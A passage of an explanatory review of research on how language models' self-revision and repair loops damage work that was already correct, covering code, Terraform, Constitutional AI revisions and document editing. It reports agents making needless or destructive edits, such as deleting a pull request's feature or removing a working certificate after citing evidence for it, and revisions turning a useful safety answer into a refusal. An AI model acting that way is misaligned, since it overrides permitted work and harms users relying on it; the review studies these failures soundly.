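The largest drop, between the first two rows, comes from using different models and settings on the same labels. The later drops come mostly from changes in the labels, although the audited set also adds the Java programs and uses a stricter rule for reading verdicts.

The last row may be somewhat too low because the search concentrated on rejected programs, so some defective programs that reviewers wrongly accepted probably still count as correct. That can't explain most of the change, though, because nearly two-thirds of the programs still labelled correct would have to be defective to bring 5.9 per cent back up to 16.0. Counting 29 other programs as defective is more debatable, since they fail only at numerical limits, such as integers too large for the language to store. If these count as correct, the two rates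 become 5.0 and 8.7 per cent.

Correcting the labels had the opposite effect on the harm from edits. Many of the original 406 edits had repaired real defects. Of the 121 edits to programs that still counted as correct, 35 (28.9 per cent) failed or didn't run. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 14.1 to 43.7 per cent, because so few programs were involved.

The two steps together give a harm rate comparable with the others. If a pipeline applied every proposed fix and otherwise kept the draft, it would break about 2.8 per cent of the correct programs under the audited labels and about 1.7 per cent under the corrected ones. The corrected rate is lower because there are fewer false alarms, which more than offsets each one being more likely to break the program. This is lower than GPT-5.5's harm rate on contest problems, but Farrag's programs were short functions and their bugs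 were planted, so reviewers had an easier job than finding the mistakes that remain in a capable model's own work.

#### Giving the reviewer a way to run code

Farrag also showed reviewers what each program returned for the examples printed in its requirement. This lowered false rejection by only 1.5 points under the audited labels, and by 0.4 under the corrected ones, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Passing a few examples is weak evidence that a program is correct, so a reviewer who objects to its behaviour on another input has little reason to withdraw the objection.

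Permission to run code didn't help much either, at least in one small trial. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, caught all 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18.2 per cent, under the audited labels. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Even if the fix worked, that didn't show the original was broken.

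### Longer projects and repeated repairs

In a larger project, a repair can break something far from the original fault. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request started from the code left after the previous one, and hidden tests checked every step. Even without repair rounds, previously working behaviour broke at some point in 23 to 43 per cent of chains, depending on the model.

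The researchers then gave the agent one chance to fix its work whenever a request failed its tests, telling it only that verification had failed. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51 to 59 per cent on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. The share in which a previously passing test failed also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Both can rise because a test that breaks at the fifth request and recovers by the twentieth counts as a regression but doesn't prevent the chain from finishing successfully. The repairs helped overall, but some damaged working code even though each followed a true report of failure.

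When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98 per cent of the needless repair rounds left the work passing. But the risk adds up over a chain of requests. If half of the correct submissions are rejected, a chain of 20 requests can include nearly ten needless rounds. With a 2 per cent risk in each round, the chance of at least one break is roughly 18 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. In the experiment, rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the gain from rejecting faulty ones.

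Model reviewers can easily make that many mistakes. The ten models were right only 53 per cent of the time when they judged whether finished implementations were correct. GPT-6 Astra and two related models rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones, while the other seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Farrag's reviewers caught about 99 per cent of the bugs, probably because those bugs were easier to find. Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that agents had made in real projects and failed to notice before submitting, which should be much harder to spot than a planted fault in a short function.

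#### Damage over many turns

Damage from revisions can also accumulate within one conversation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 short programming tasks and followed each with seven requests for additions such as input validation, caching or logging. They ran the original tests after every turn. By the eighth turn, 40 to 73 per cent of tasks passed fewer of those tests than at the start. GPT-4o's average share of passing tests fell from 90.2 to 72.4 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.1 to 31.6.

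These figures overstate how often revision alone would break working code, because each turn added a requirement that could conflict with earlier ones. The most common fault in a sample of 384 failures, at 28.6 per cent, was a new check so strict that it rejected input the program had previously handled. When asked to reject invalid input, the model has to decide what is invalid, and a bad decision makes the original tests fail. An instruction to make a working program "more robust" could easily have the same effect in a revision loop.

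The amount of code being repaired also matters. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) had models find and repair security faults in web applications, then ran functional tests and simulated attacks. Repairs to single files were the most likely to leave the software both secure and working, and repairs to whole projects were the least likely. Damage rates measured on short functions may therefore understate the damage in larger codebases.

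#### Apparent security regressions in Terraform

The way researchers match results before and after a repair can also inflate a count of regressions. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had two models generate Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure such as storage and network rules, and repair them for up to five rounds using error messages from a syntax checker and a security scanner. Earlier papers on Terraform repair had reported the best score so far at each round, which hides every regression because it can never fall.

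Of 5,968 runs, 13.8 per cent appeared to have at least one regression, meaning a security check that passed before a repair and failed after it. Under a stricter count, the figure was 3.3 per cent. The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a file. If a file defines two storage buckets and only one is encrypted, the encryption check both passes and fails. The looser count included any check with a pass before the repair and a failure after it, so it would flag this file even if the repair had changed neither bucket. Under the stricter count, a check had to have only passes before the repair and only failures after it.

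About 76 per cent of the flagged runs were not regressions under the strict count, and Agyekum and Santos conclude that most apparent regressions were measurement artifacts. The strict count also removed the difference between two models in runs where they could retrieve security documentation. Under the looser count, Mistral Large regressed in 33 to 41 per cent of these runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2 to 5 per cent, but neither regressed under the strict count.

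The strict count, in turn, misses some regressions. If both buckets start with encryption and a repair removes it from one, security has got worse, but the regression isn't counted because the check still passes on the other bucket. The true figure is probably between 3.3 and 13.8 per cent of runs, though those percentages include runs with no repair to measure. Among the 4,440 repair steps with scanner results from before and after, 5.2 per cent had a regression by the strict count and 24.8 per cent by the looser one.

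Large rewrites were riskier by either count. Steps with an apparent regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps, and most added, removed or replaced whole sections of the file.

### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

Self-Debug's gains were measured against the original draft, so a model that simply tried the problem again might have done as well. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this on three small Qwen coding models, with up to eight retries for each failed program. In one condition, the model received its failed program and the test output before each retry. In another, it received only the original problem.

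| Model size | Retries with test output | Retries from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| 3 billion | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| 7 billion | 81.0% | 82.0% |

Starting again worked better than repair for the two smaller models and equally well for the largest. The smallest model passed 56.6 per cent of tasks on its first attempt. Repair with test output seemed to add 12.2 points, but starting again added 18.3. Telling a model only that its program was wrong worked about as well as showing it the real test output.

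Verma attributes revision's worse results to models staying too close to the failed program. When the models saw their old code, 33 to 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous version, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh. In two families of models, the gap in results shrank as first drafts improved, so it may be small or absent in much stronger models.

But stronger models get stuck in a similar way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) describes repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over up to ten attempts. About 38 per cent of the programs that never recovered stayed the same wrong program throughout, and this rose to 49 per cent when the model could see its full history of attempts. A failed draft was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. Repair therefore succeeded mainly on tasks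 where a fresh attempt would have had a reasonable chance.

This evidence weakens the case for using repair to fix bad drafts, but it can't show how often repair breaks good ones. Verma's system retried only failed programs and stopped as soon as one passed the full set of tests, so its harm rate was zero by design, as it is under the answer-key stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised.

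Fresh attempts also carry a risk when no complete test suite is available to choose among them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ways of improving code using equal numbers of model calls. One method was to write several independent programs and rank them, mainly by the warnings from a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it). It matched or beat self-refinement and a separate reviewer in at least 13 of every 16 comparisons of complexity, judges' ratings and security. On two of the four models, however, the chosen program became less likely to pass hidden tests as the number of candidates grew, because tidy but incorrect code sometimes ranked highest.

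### What a passing test suite cannot show

A test suite checks only the inputs it contains. In the experiment by Maimon and colleagues, a developer who had only the public tests printed in each problem would have missed most of the programs that revision broke. Judged by those tests, revision broke about 1.8 per cent of the programs that had passed, compared with 8.7 per cent on the private tests.

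Farrag's results for buggy programs suggest a similar problem. The proposed fixes passed on 98.0 per cent of MBPP tasks that had only the original tests, often just three, and on 68.0 per cent of those with many more tests. The tasks were different, so the larger test sets may not explain the whole gap.

Revisions checked against public tests can still break behaviour that those tests don't cover. In one method Kadam compared, models revised code in response to analyser warnings, with public tests as a safeguard. This still reduced correctness on hidden HumanEval tests by up to 9.94 points compared with a single attempt. Part of the loss may be specific to HumanEval, because the models had probably seen its solutions in training. Kadam found that no method clearly changed correctness on contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

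A revision can also make code slower, harder to read or easier to attack without failing ordinary functional tests. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, and only 70 measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve. The review cites a benchmark of web back ends in which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. In another benchmark it cites, GPT-4's programs took about three times as long to run as human solutions on average.

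Even a perfect set of functional tests would, in many cases, not show which version of a program is better. In 84.6 per cent of Maimon and colleagues' cases, the first and last versions either both passed or both failed the private tests. Some of those programs hadn't changed at all, but for the rest, the test results give no reason to prefer either version.

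## Constitutional revision and other open-ended text

Essays, advice and answers to sensitive questions have no test suite and usually no answer key, so a model needs another standard for revising them. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses a short list of written principles. A model revises its answers to fit the principles, and the revisions become training data.

### How Constitutional AI makes its training data

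Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The first stage of their method, the supervised stage, works like this:

1. The model receives a prompt designed to provoke harmful content and writes a draft. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an app for it.
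2. The system picks one of 16 principles at random. Each principle has an instruction for the critique and a matching one for the revision.
3. The model critiques the draft. In the wifi example, it objects that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
4. The model rewrites the draft. The new answer advises against the hack and warns of legal trouble.
5. The revision takes the draft's place, the system picks another principle, and the cycle repeats until there are four revisions.
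6. The researchers fine-tune a model on the original prompts and the revised answers.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" applied repeated critique and revision to 182,831 prompts, which produced about 731,000 revisions. The paper's overview describes training only on the final revisions, but its detailed description includes revisions from every step. If the detailed description is correct, the model was trained to imitate both a good second revision and a worse third one.

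No step checks whether a revision is better than the version before it. The choice of prompts reduces this risk, since people wrote many of them to provoke bad answers and most drafts had plenty to fix. The risk doesn't apply to the 135,296 ordinary prompts that Bai and colleagues added, because they paired each one with two unrevised answers from the helpful model.

The second stage of Constitutional AI trains on preference labels that come from a model's judgment, unlike pipelines that assume a revision is better than the original. The fine-tuned model writes two separate answers to the same prompt. Another model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and estimates which is less harmful. That estimate becomes the label. Neither answer is a revision of the other, so the label can't come from their order, but it can still be wrong if the judging model is biased.

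### Scores over successive revisions

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and all four revisions with three reward models trained on human comparisons, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, and one for both combined. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones added little. They also warned that these scores become less reliable at high values, so the continued rise after the first revision is fairly weak evidence of further improvement.

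The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because every prompt in this test came from the set designed to provoke harm. Refusing to help someone hack into a network makes the answer less helpful to that person, as intended. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) distinguishes this intentional safety from an unintentional loss of usefulness, but a single helpfulness score mixes the two. The scores are also averages, with no count of the individual answers that got worse.

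Even the largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, though its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Asking for a revision without a critique gave lower harmlessness scores in small models but made almost no difference in large ones. The critique probably added little for large models because the revision instruction already included removing harmful content.

In one published example, the model kept revising an answer that was already good. The prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision condemned theft and suggested food banks. The second critique called this answer "perfect", but the model rewrote it anyway, with trivial changes. The third critique asked for a statement that theft is illegal, which the answer already contained. The fourth said that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, although the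 prompt mentioned no children. The last revision was still far better than the draft, but it no longer said that theft is illegal, a relevant fact that the first revision had included.

### A useful answer turned into a refusal

A revision can improve an answer by one criterion and make it worse by another. In a hypothetical example, someone asks which cleaning products they should never mix. The draft warns against combining bleach with ammonia or acidic cleaners, explains that both mixtures release toxic gas, and says to get to fresh air if they are mixed. A critic looking for dangerous content objects that the answer explains how to make toxic gas. The reviser replaces the answer with a refusal to discuss combining chemicals.

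Suppose a judge scores harmlessness and helpfulness out of 10. The revision raises harmlessness from 8 to 9 and lowers helpfulness from 9 to 2. If harmlessness has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$, the overall score changes by

$$w \cdot 1 - (1-w)\cdot 7 = 8w - 7$$

The revision scores higher overall than the original only if harmlessness gets more than seven-eighths of the weight, so a pipeline that measures only harmlessness records an improvement. Even the harmlessness score is debatable, because a person who doesn't get the warning may mix the products.

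*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) concludes from several existing benchmarks that models commonly refuse safe prompts that look risky. Those benchmarks test a model's answer to a prompt, so they can't show how often revision turns a useful draft into a refusal. Bai and colleagues found that revised answers were rarely evasive, but that observation came from prompts designed to provoke harm.

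In a small replication, *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) found during early testing that their models flagged and changed harmless drafts. They prevented this by listing the kinds of harm to look for and telling the critic to recommend refusal only "if necessary". They don't report how often it happened before the change, but the fix suggests that a small difference in prompt wording can determine how many good drafts a critic damages.

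### Later tests on harmful prompts

In the main experiment, Chacón Menke and Phan used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal activity to suppress refusals, so that any safety in the revised answers had to come from the critique and rewrite. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts and revised each answer once.

The two Llama-based models became much safer, and one eliminated harmful answers in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved less, often because the critique missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, which could make it more dangerous. Llama-3.1 often identified the harm but only added a warning, leaving the harmful content in place.

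The method used to suppress refusals may partly explain the differences between models. It lowered Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to random guessing, but barely changed the Llama models' scores. The results for single categories of harm are rough because each category had only 15 prompts.

A larger test replaced Anthropic's principles with criminal law. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into five themes, such as fraud and violence, and gave the model the relevant articles of the French Penal Code. The model critiqued its draft against those articles and revised it once. For comparison, they ran four rounds of constitutional critique and revision on the same 1,000 prompts. They didn't train a model on the results of either method.

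GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 answers that each model marked as harmful, with GPT-5's figure first.

| Model | Drafts | After four constitutional revisions | After one statutory revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 / 66.3 | 14.5 / 19.2 | 3.6 / 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 / 94.1 | 29.5 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 30.3 |
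| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3 / 66.0 | 14.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 6.8 |

Both methods made the answers much safer overall. The paper's main figure for Statutory AI, a reduction of 52 to 59 percentage points, is based on GPT-5's judgements. Gemini's judgements give a reduction of 57 to 64 points. The comparison between the methods is less certain because the researchers kept only prompts that fitted the five themes for which they had chosen laws. They did not test whether Constitutional AI's broader principles would help with other prompts.

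The totals don't show how many harmless drafts became harmful, but they sometimes limit how many could have. By GPT-5's count, Gemini wrote 377 harmless drafts, and 36 of its answers were harmful after statutory revision. Its harm rate was therefore at most 9.5 per cent, and its recovery rate was at least 94 per cent. Mistral wrote 194 harmless drafts and ended with 218 harmful answers, so its totals set no useful limit on the harm rate.

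Readers also can't tell from these results how many of the 377 harmless drafts became less useful. Delage and colleagues had the judges give each method a second score, which was supposed to fall if a revision became purely evasive. In all 12 published results, this score equals 100 minus the percentage of harmful answers, so usefulness appears to have had no effect on it. Perhaps no harmless revision was evasive enough to lose credit, or perhaps the judges repeated their verdict on harm.

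### What counts as worse without an answer key

A revision is clearly worse, however the criteria are weighted, if it loses on at least one relevant criterion and gains on none. The last revision in the grocery example comes close, since it dropped a relevant fact without making the answer noticeably safer. When a revision gains on one criterion and loses on another, as with the cleaning products, whether it is better or worse depends on how much each criterion matters.

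A checklist can make some of these criteria explicit. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues derived most of their checklists from reference answers, and experts with doctorates judged 96.1 per cent of a sample of 854 items appropriate. If an answer meets an item before revision but not afterwards, that is therefore reasonable evidence that the revision damaged it, though a checklist can't detect the loss of something it doesn't mention.

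Another approach is to test whether the text still works for its intended purpose. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time starting from its previous version. After each round, the researchers trained other models to use the notes for two tasks. These models predicted whether a patient would return to hospital about as well as before, but they assigned diagnosis codes less accurately, sometimes by a large margin, because the rewritten notes had lost fine clinical details.

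A revision of a person's own writing should also preserve its meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and the feedback an expert had given each student. It compared three models' revisions of the first drafts with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did and tended to push the essays in the same direction, even when asked only to correct grammar. In one such correction, Claude Haiku changed a student's claim that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

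The measurements of meaning come from numerical representations of whole essays, so a large shift isn't necessarily bad. But the reversed sentence is clearly an error, and a reader who saw only the polished version would have no reason to suspect it.

Asking writers whether they are satisfied may not reveal the loss either. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on a model to write an essay were about as satisfied as those who wrote without one, but felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who rely on one heavily.

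### Expert ratings of refined business briefs

Blind ratings by experts can combine many criteria into a single judgement. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals, who compared model-written briefs about public companies. A model then refined the briefs in two ways, one using the experts' written critiques and the other using only their votes for the best of three versions.

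For the final test, the researchers chose 50 questions on which the experts had agreed most strongly about the best brief. Another 100 professionals rated that brief and its two refinements from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. The original briefs averaged 6.87, the refinements based on critiques 7.33, and those based on votes 7.29. Both gains were statistically significant.

The original still had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions, compared with 22 for the version based on critiques and 10 for the version based on votes. If all three had been equally good, each would have won about 17 times. The overall gain therefore came largely from big improvements to weak briefs, and we can infer little from it about whether any particular brief improved. With only about ten ratings per question, some of the original's wins and some of the refinements' wins were probably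 luck.

Briefs that originally scored 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average after refinement, while some of the weakest gained as much as 4. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to unnecessary restructuring that made strong briefs less specific. This fits the evidence from mathematics and code that revision can harm good drafts more than weak ones.

But the size of the drop is probably overstated, because the researchers used the same ratings to identify the strongest originals and to measure how far they fell. A brief can score 9 partly because its raters happened to like it, and its refinement may get less favorable raters. This regression to the mean would produce an apparent loss even if refinement had no effect.

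The same problem affects the reported correlation of −0.90 between an original's score and its gain. If the original and refined scores were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation would still be about −0.71. It would be closer to −1 if the refined scores varied less than the originals. A better test would use one group of raters to identify the strong originals and another to measure the change.

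The professionals mainly judged whether a brief was useful and well presented, so their ratings could also miss factual errors. Ling and colleagues warn that refinement can introduce false statements. A revised brief with a clearer table but a wrong profit margin could score higher than the original if no rater checked the figure.

### Damage to documents during editing

Changes to content are easier to detect when the correct final document is known in advance. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) paired each edit with its reverse. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original.

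The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, music notation and computer code. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would count as serious damage but changing it to 0.2 kilograms would not. After 20 edits, the documents had lost half their score on average. For the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the average loss was about 25 per cent. But 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

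Most of the loss in those averages came from a few large failures rather than gradual damage. Each step consisted of an edit and its reverse, and steps in which a document lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19.1 points over the 20 edits. Only 38.1 per cent of its runs contained such a step, but these failures caused 86.3 per cent of its loss, or roughly 43 points in each affected run. Most of the other documents probably lost very little.

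Even a single edit and its reverse could seriously damage a document. After the first pair, Gemini's average score was still 96.8, but 6.5 per cent of its documents had lost at least 10 points. A developer who saw only the average might reasonably think the edits were almost harmless.

These losses aren't harm rates for ordinary revision, because the tasks required major restructuring and the scoring counted any change in content as damage, whereas a normal revision is supposed to change some content. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the experiment as a stress test that didn't measure user satisfaction or whether the model completed its task. It adds that working products can reduce the damage by checking edits as they go. Models were also improving quickly. GPT-4o's final score was 14.7, while GPT-5.4,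 released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

The damage was hard to detect without the specialised scoring programs. General measures of text similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25 per cent of the variation in the programs' scores. Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Such errors may be harder to notice than deletions, because a recipe that wrongly calls for 800 grams of butter still looks complete.

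## Why models change work that was already good

Revision spoils a correct draft only if the model changes the draft and the change breaks it. The harm rate is therefore the product of two chances:

$$H = e \times b$$

Here $e$ is the chance that the model edits a correct draft (a false alarm), and $b$ is the chance that such an edit makes the draft incorrect (a faulty rewrite). If a reviser edits 300 of 1,000 correct drafts and makes 60 of those 300 incorrect, $e$ is 30 per cent, $b$ is 20 per cent and the harm rate is 6 per cent. Halving either chance would halve the harm rate. A better critic mainly lowers $e$, and a more careful reviser lowers $b$.

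Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use this product to work out when it pays to revise only some drafts. Let $e'$ be the chance that the model edits an incorrect draft, and $r$ the chance that the edit repairs it. With starting accuracy $A_0$, revision raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{e'}{e} > \frac{A_0\,b}{(1-A_0)\,r}$$

Suppose a model starts at 90 per cent accuracy, and its edits break 20 per cent of the good drafts it edits and repair half of the bad ones. To raise its accuracy, it has to edit bad drafts at more than 3.6 times the rate it edits good ones. If each question has only one right answer, any change to a correct answer breaks it, and the required ratio rises to 18.

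On yes-or-no questions, $r$ is also 1, because changing a wrong answer always corrects it. In Zhang's BoolQ counts, Llama-3.1-70B changed its wrong answers about 6.4 times as often as its right ones, so it was better than chance at picking out wrong answers. But because it was usually right the first time, it needed a ratio of 8.4 to gain accuracy.

### Instructions that presume a fault

Asking a model to improve an answer implies that something is wrong with it. Zhang tested the effect of wording by giving 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ drafts. The neutral instruction asked the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others encouraged the model to keep its answer, one mildly and one strongly. The remaining two encouraged it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

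All five instructions lowered mean accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Forceful instructions to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This is expected when most drafts are right. If a model with 85 per cent accuracy chose answers to switch at random, it would spoil about 5.7 right answers for every wrong one it corrected.

Accuracy also fell when models were told to keep their answer, which is hard to explain by a presumption that the answer was wrong. Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for this comparison, and an average over 11 models can hide a large loss in one or two of them. The evidence that forceful instructions to switch do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the milder instructions.

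Wording has a similar effect on coding agents, which can read and edit files and run commands. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports, each with code in which the bug was already fixed (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*). The correct response was to leave the code alone, apart from any tests or documentation. The table shows, for two of the models, the percentage of tasks handled correctly under each instruction.

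| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking for a check didn't help unless the instruction also said what to do if the check found nothing. Under the last two instructions, Sonnet recognised about equally often that the bug was already fixed, in 79.5 and 81.0 per cent of runs, according to a model that labelled the records. But it left the code alone 15 percentage points more often when the instruction said that was acceptable. So in many of the other runs, Sonnet edited the code even though it had recognised that the bug was fixed.

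The same instruction made agents more likely to wrongly leave a partly fixed bug alone. On 150 tasks with a faulty earlier fix, Sonnet made this mistake in 70.7 per cent of cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3 per cent when also told it could leave the code unchanged. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3 to 93.6 per cent. The instruction reduced both $e$ and $e'$, so it made the agents more reluctant to edit without making them better at telling good code from bad.

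A critic's instructions can also avoid presuming that the answer contains an error. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the critic to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, to report only specific errors of fact or logic, and, if it finds none, to reply "No errors found."

### Editing when nothing needs editing

Models also make needless edits when nobody has reported a particular fault. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) had three Claude models review 30 pull requests (proposed changes to a code project), of which 25 had planted defects and five were clean. Each model reviewed each clean pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems and keep its changes minimal.

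In 25 runs each on clean pull requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 (64 per cent), Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Fable 5.1 in 20 (80 per cent). In its other five runs, Fable deleted the feature the pull request was meant to add, so it also changed the code every time. The average change ranged from about 8 lines for Haiku to 22 for Fable.

In another set of runs, the models received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial program that checks code against a project's own rules. It found nothing to fix in the clean pull requests, and the models made no code edits in any of the 75 runs. But these models were told only to fix the checker's findings, while models working alone were told to look for problems. The result shows that needless edits stop when a reliable checker decides what to fix, but not that the findings improved the models' own judgement.

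The sample is also very small, because all the runs on clean code used the same five pull requests. Wynter works for the company that makes the checker. The paper discloses both this and the difference in instructions.

Outside feedback from a general reviewer didn't stop needless edits. Haiku and Sonnet each edited clean code in 12 of 15 runs after receiving comments from GitHub Copilot's automated review. A checker can also lead a model to fix too little. In one defective pull request, four calls to a function were broken, but CodeAssure reported only one. Haiku fixed just that call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four every time when working alone.

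These figures measure how often models edit good code, but are much weaker evidence of how often the edits break it. Deleting a feature is clearly damage, but Wynter didn't test whether the smaller edits changed how the code behaved. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't measure this either. In their sample of Sonnet's runs with needless edits, 87.1 per cent included changes to code unrelated to the report and 47.1 per cent included changes with no meaningful effect.

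When a task does require a change, agents don't seem to over-edit more than human developers do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) estimates that about 11 per cent of the code units in an agent's patch are unnecessary, compared with about 14 per cent in developers' patches for the same tasks. So the main problem is deciding whether to edit at all.

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that training causes this bias, because most of the coding tasks used in reinforcement learning require a change. A model trained only on such tasks would get no reward for leaving code alone. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on a different mix of tasks. They also examined whether more reasoning helped, but raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting increased the share of tasks in which it correctly left the code alone only from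 61.5 to 65.8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

### Deference to accusations

Models often act on critiques that call work faulty, even when the critiques are wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in six fields. Each scored run began with verifiably correct work that the agent had either inherited or just completed. A message, file or other part of the workspace then wrongly attributed a later problem to that work, without specifying what to change.

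In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault and asks the agent to fix it. The workspace contains the ticket that approved the certificate, but the information needed to tell whether the certificate caused the fault is on the provider's system, which the agent can't reach. The agent should leave the certificate in place and ask for that information.

Mao and colleagues scored damage by replaying a fixed set of later events on the state the agent left behind. In the certificate task, a program attempts 60 secure connections, which all succeed if the approved certificate is still in place and all fail if the agent has removed it. The score therefore doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent explains its decision.

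In Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents, accusations led fourteen models to damage correct work in 12.5 to 60.06 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate and MiniMax-M2.7 the highest. Accusations placed in a project's standing instructions were especially likely to cause damage, perhaps because agents treated them as part of the job.

Models often damaged good work even after finding evidence that supported it. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7 per cent of runs, and in nearly three-fifths of those it had first cited the supporting evidence. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it. Weaker models more often accepted the blame without making full use of the evidence. A second model judged how each agent used evidence, and it agreed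 with experts in 88.3 per cent of the runs they checked, so how often each pattern occurred is less certain than the damage itself.

Revision loops usually rewrite work the model has just finished, and models didn't clearly defend such work more firmly than work they had inherited. Agents were about 7 percentage points less likely to cite evidence in defending work they had just finished than in defending inherited work, although the average damage was slightly lower.

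Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The one that prevented damage most effectively was a gate that monitored the run's record for signs that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence. When it detected them, it blocked the next irreversible action until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the action. The gate cut average damage by 74 per cent and the share of runs with any damage from 41.9 to 10.8 per cent. A written rule requiring such evidence before any reversal of verified work reduced that share to 13.2 per cent, even with no gate to enforce it.

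These results probably overstate how well all three safeguards work. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have a perfect damage score. Mao and colleagues leave true accusations to future work. Testing them matters because a safeguard against needless edits can also prevent necessary ones, as one instruction did with Gloaguen and colleagues' partly fixed bugs.

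Models don't accept every false claim so readily. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models in an adversarial test adopted claims from an outside source at most 3.3 per cent of the time. The paper's main test set contained only wrong reasoning steps, so it couldn't measure how often an objection makes a model change a correct one. CAVE-Bench is a hard case because it hides the facts that would settle the dispute. A critique of an arithmetic answer is easier to check, but one about an essay's tone or emphasis may be just as hard to settle.

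### Finding an error and repairing it

A model can be good at repairing errors but bad at finding them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately, using 2,186 worked solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, each labelled with the location of its first mistake, if any. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none only 52.87 per cent of the time. People without special training agreed with one another almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled.

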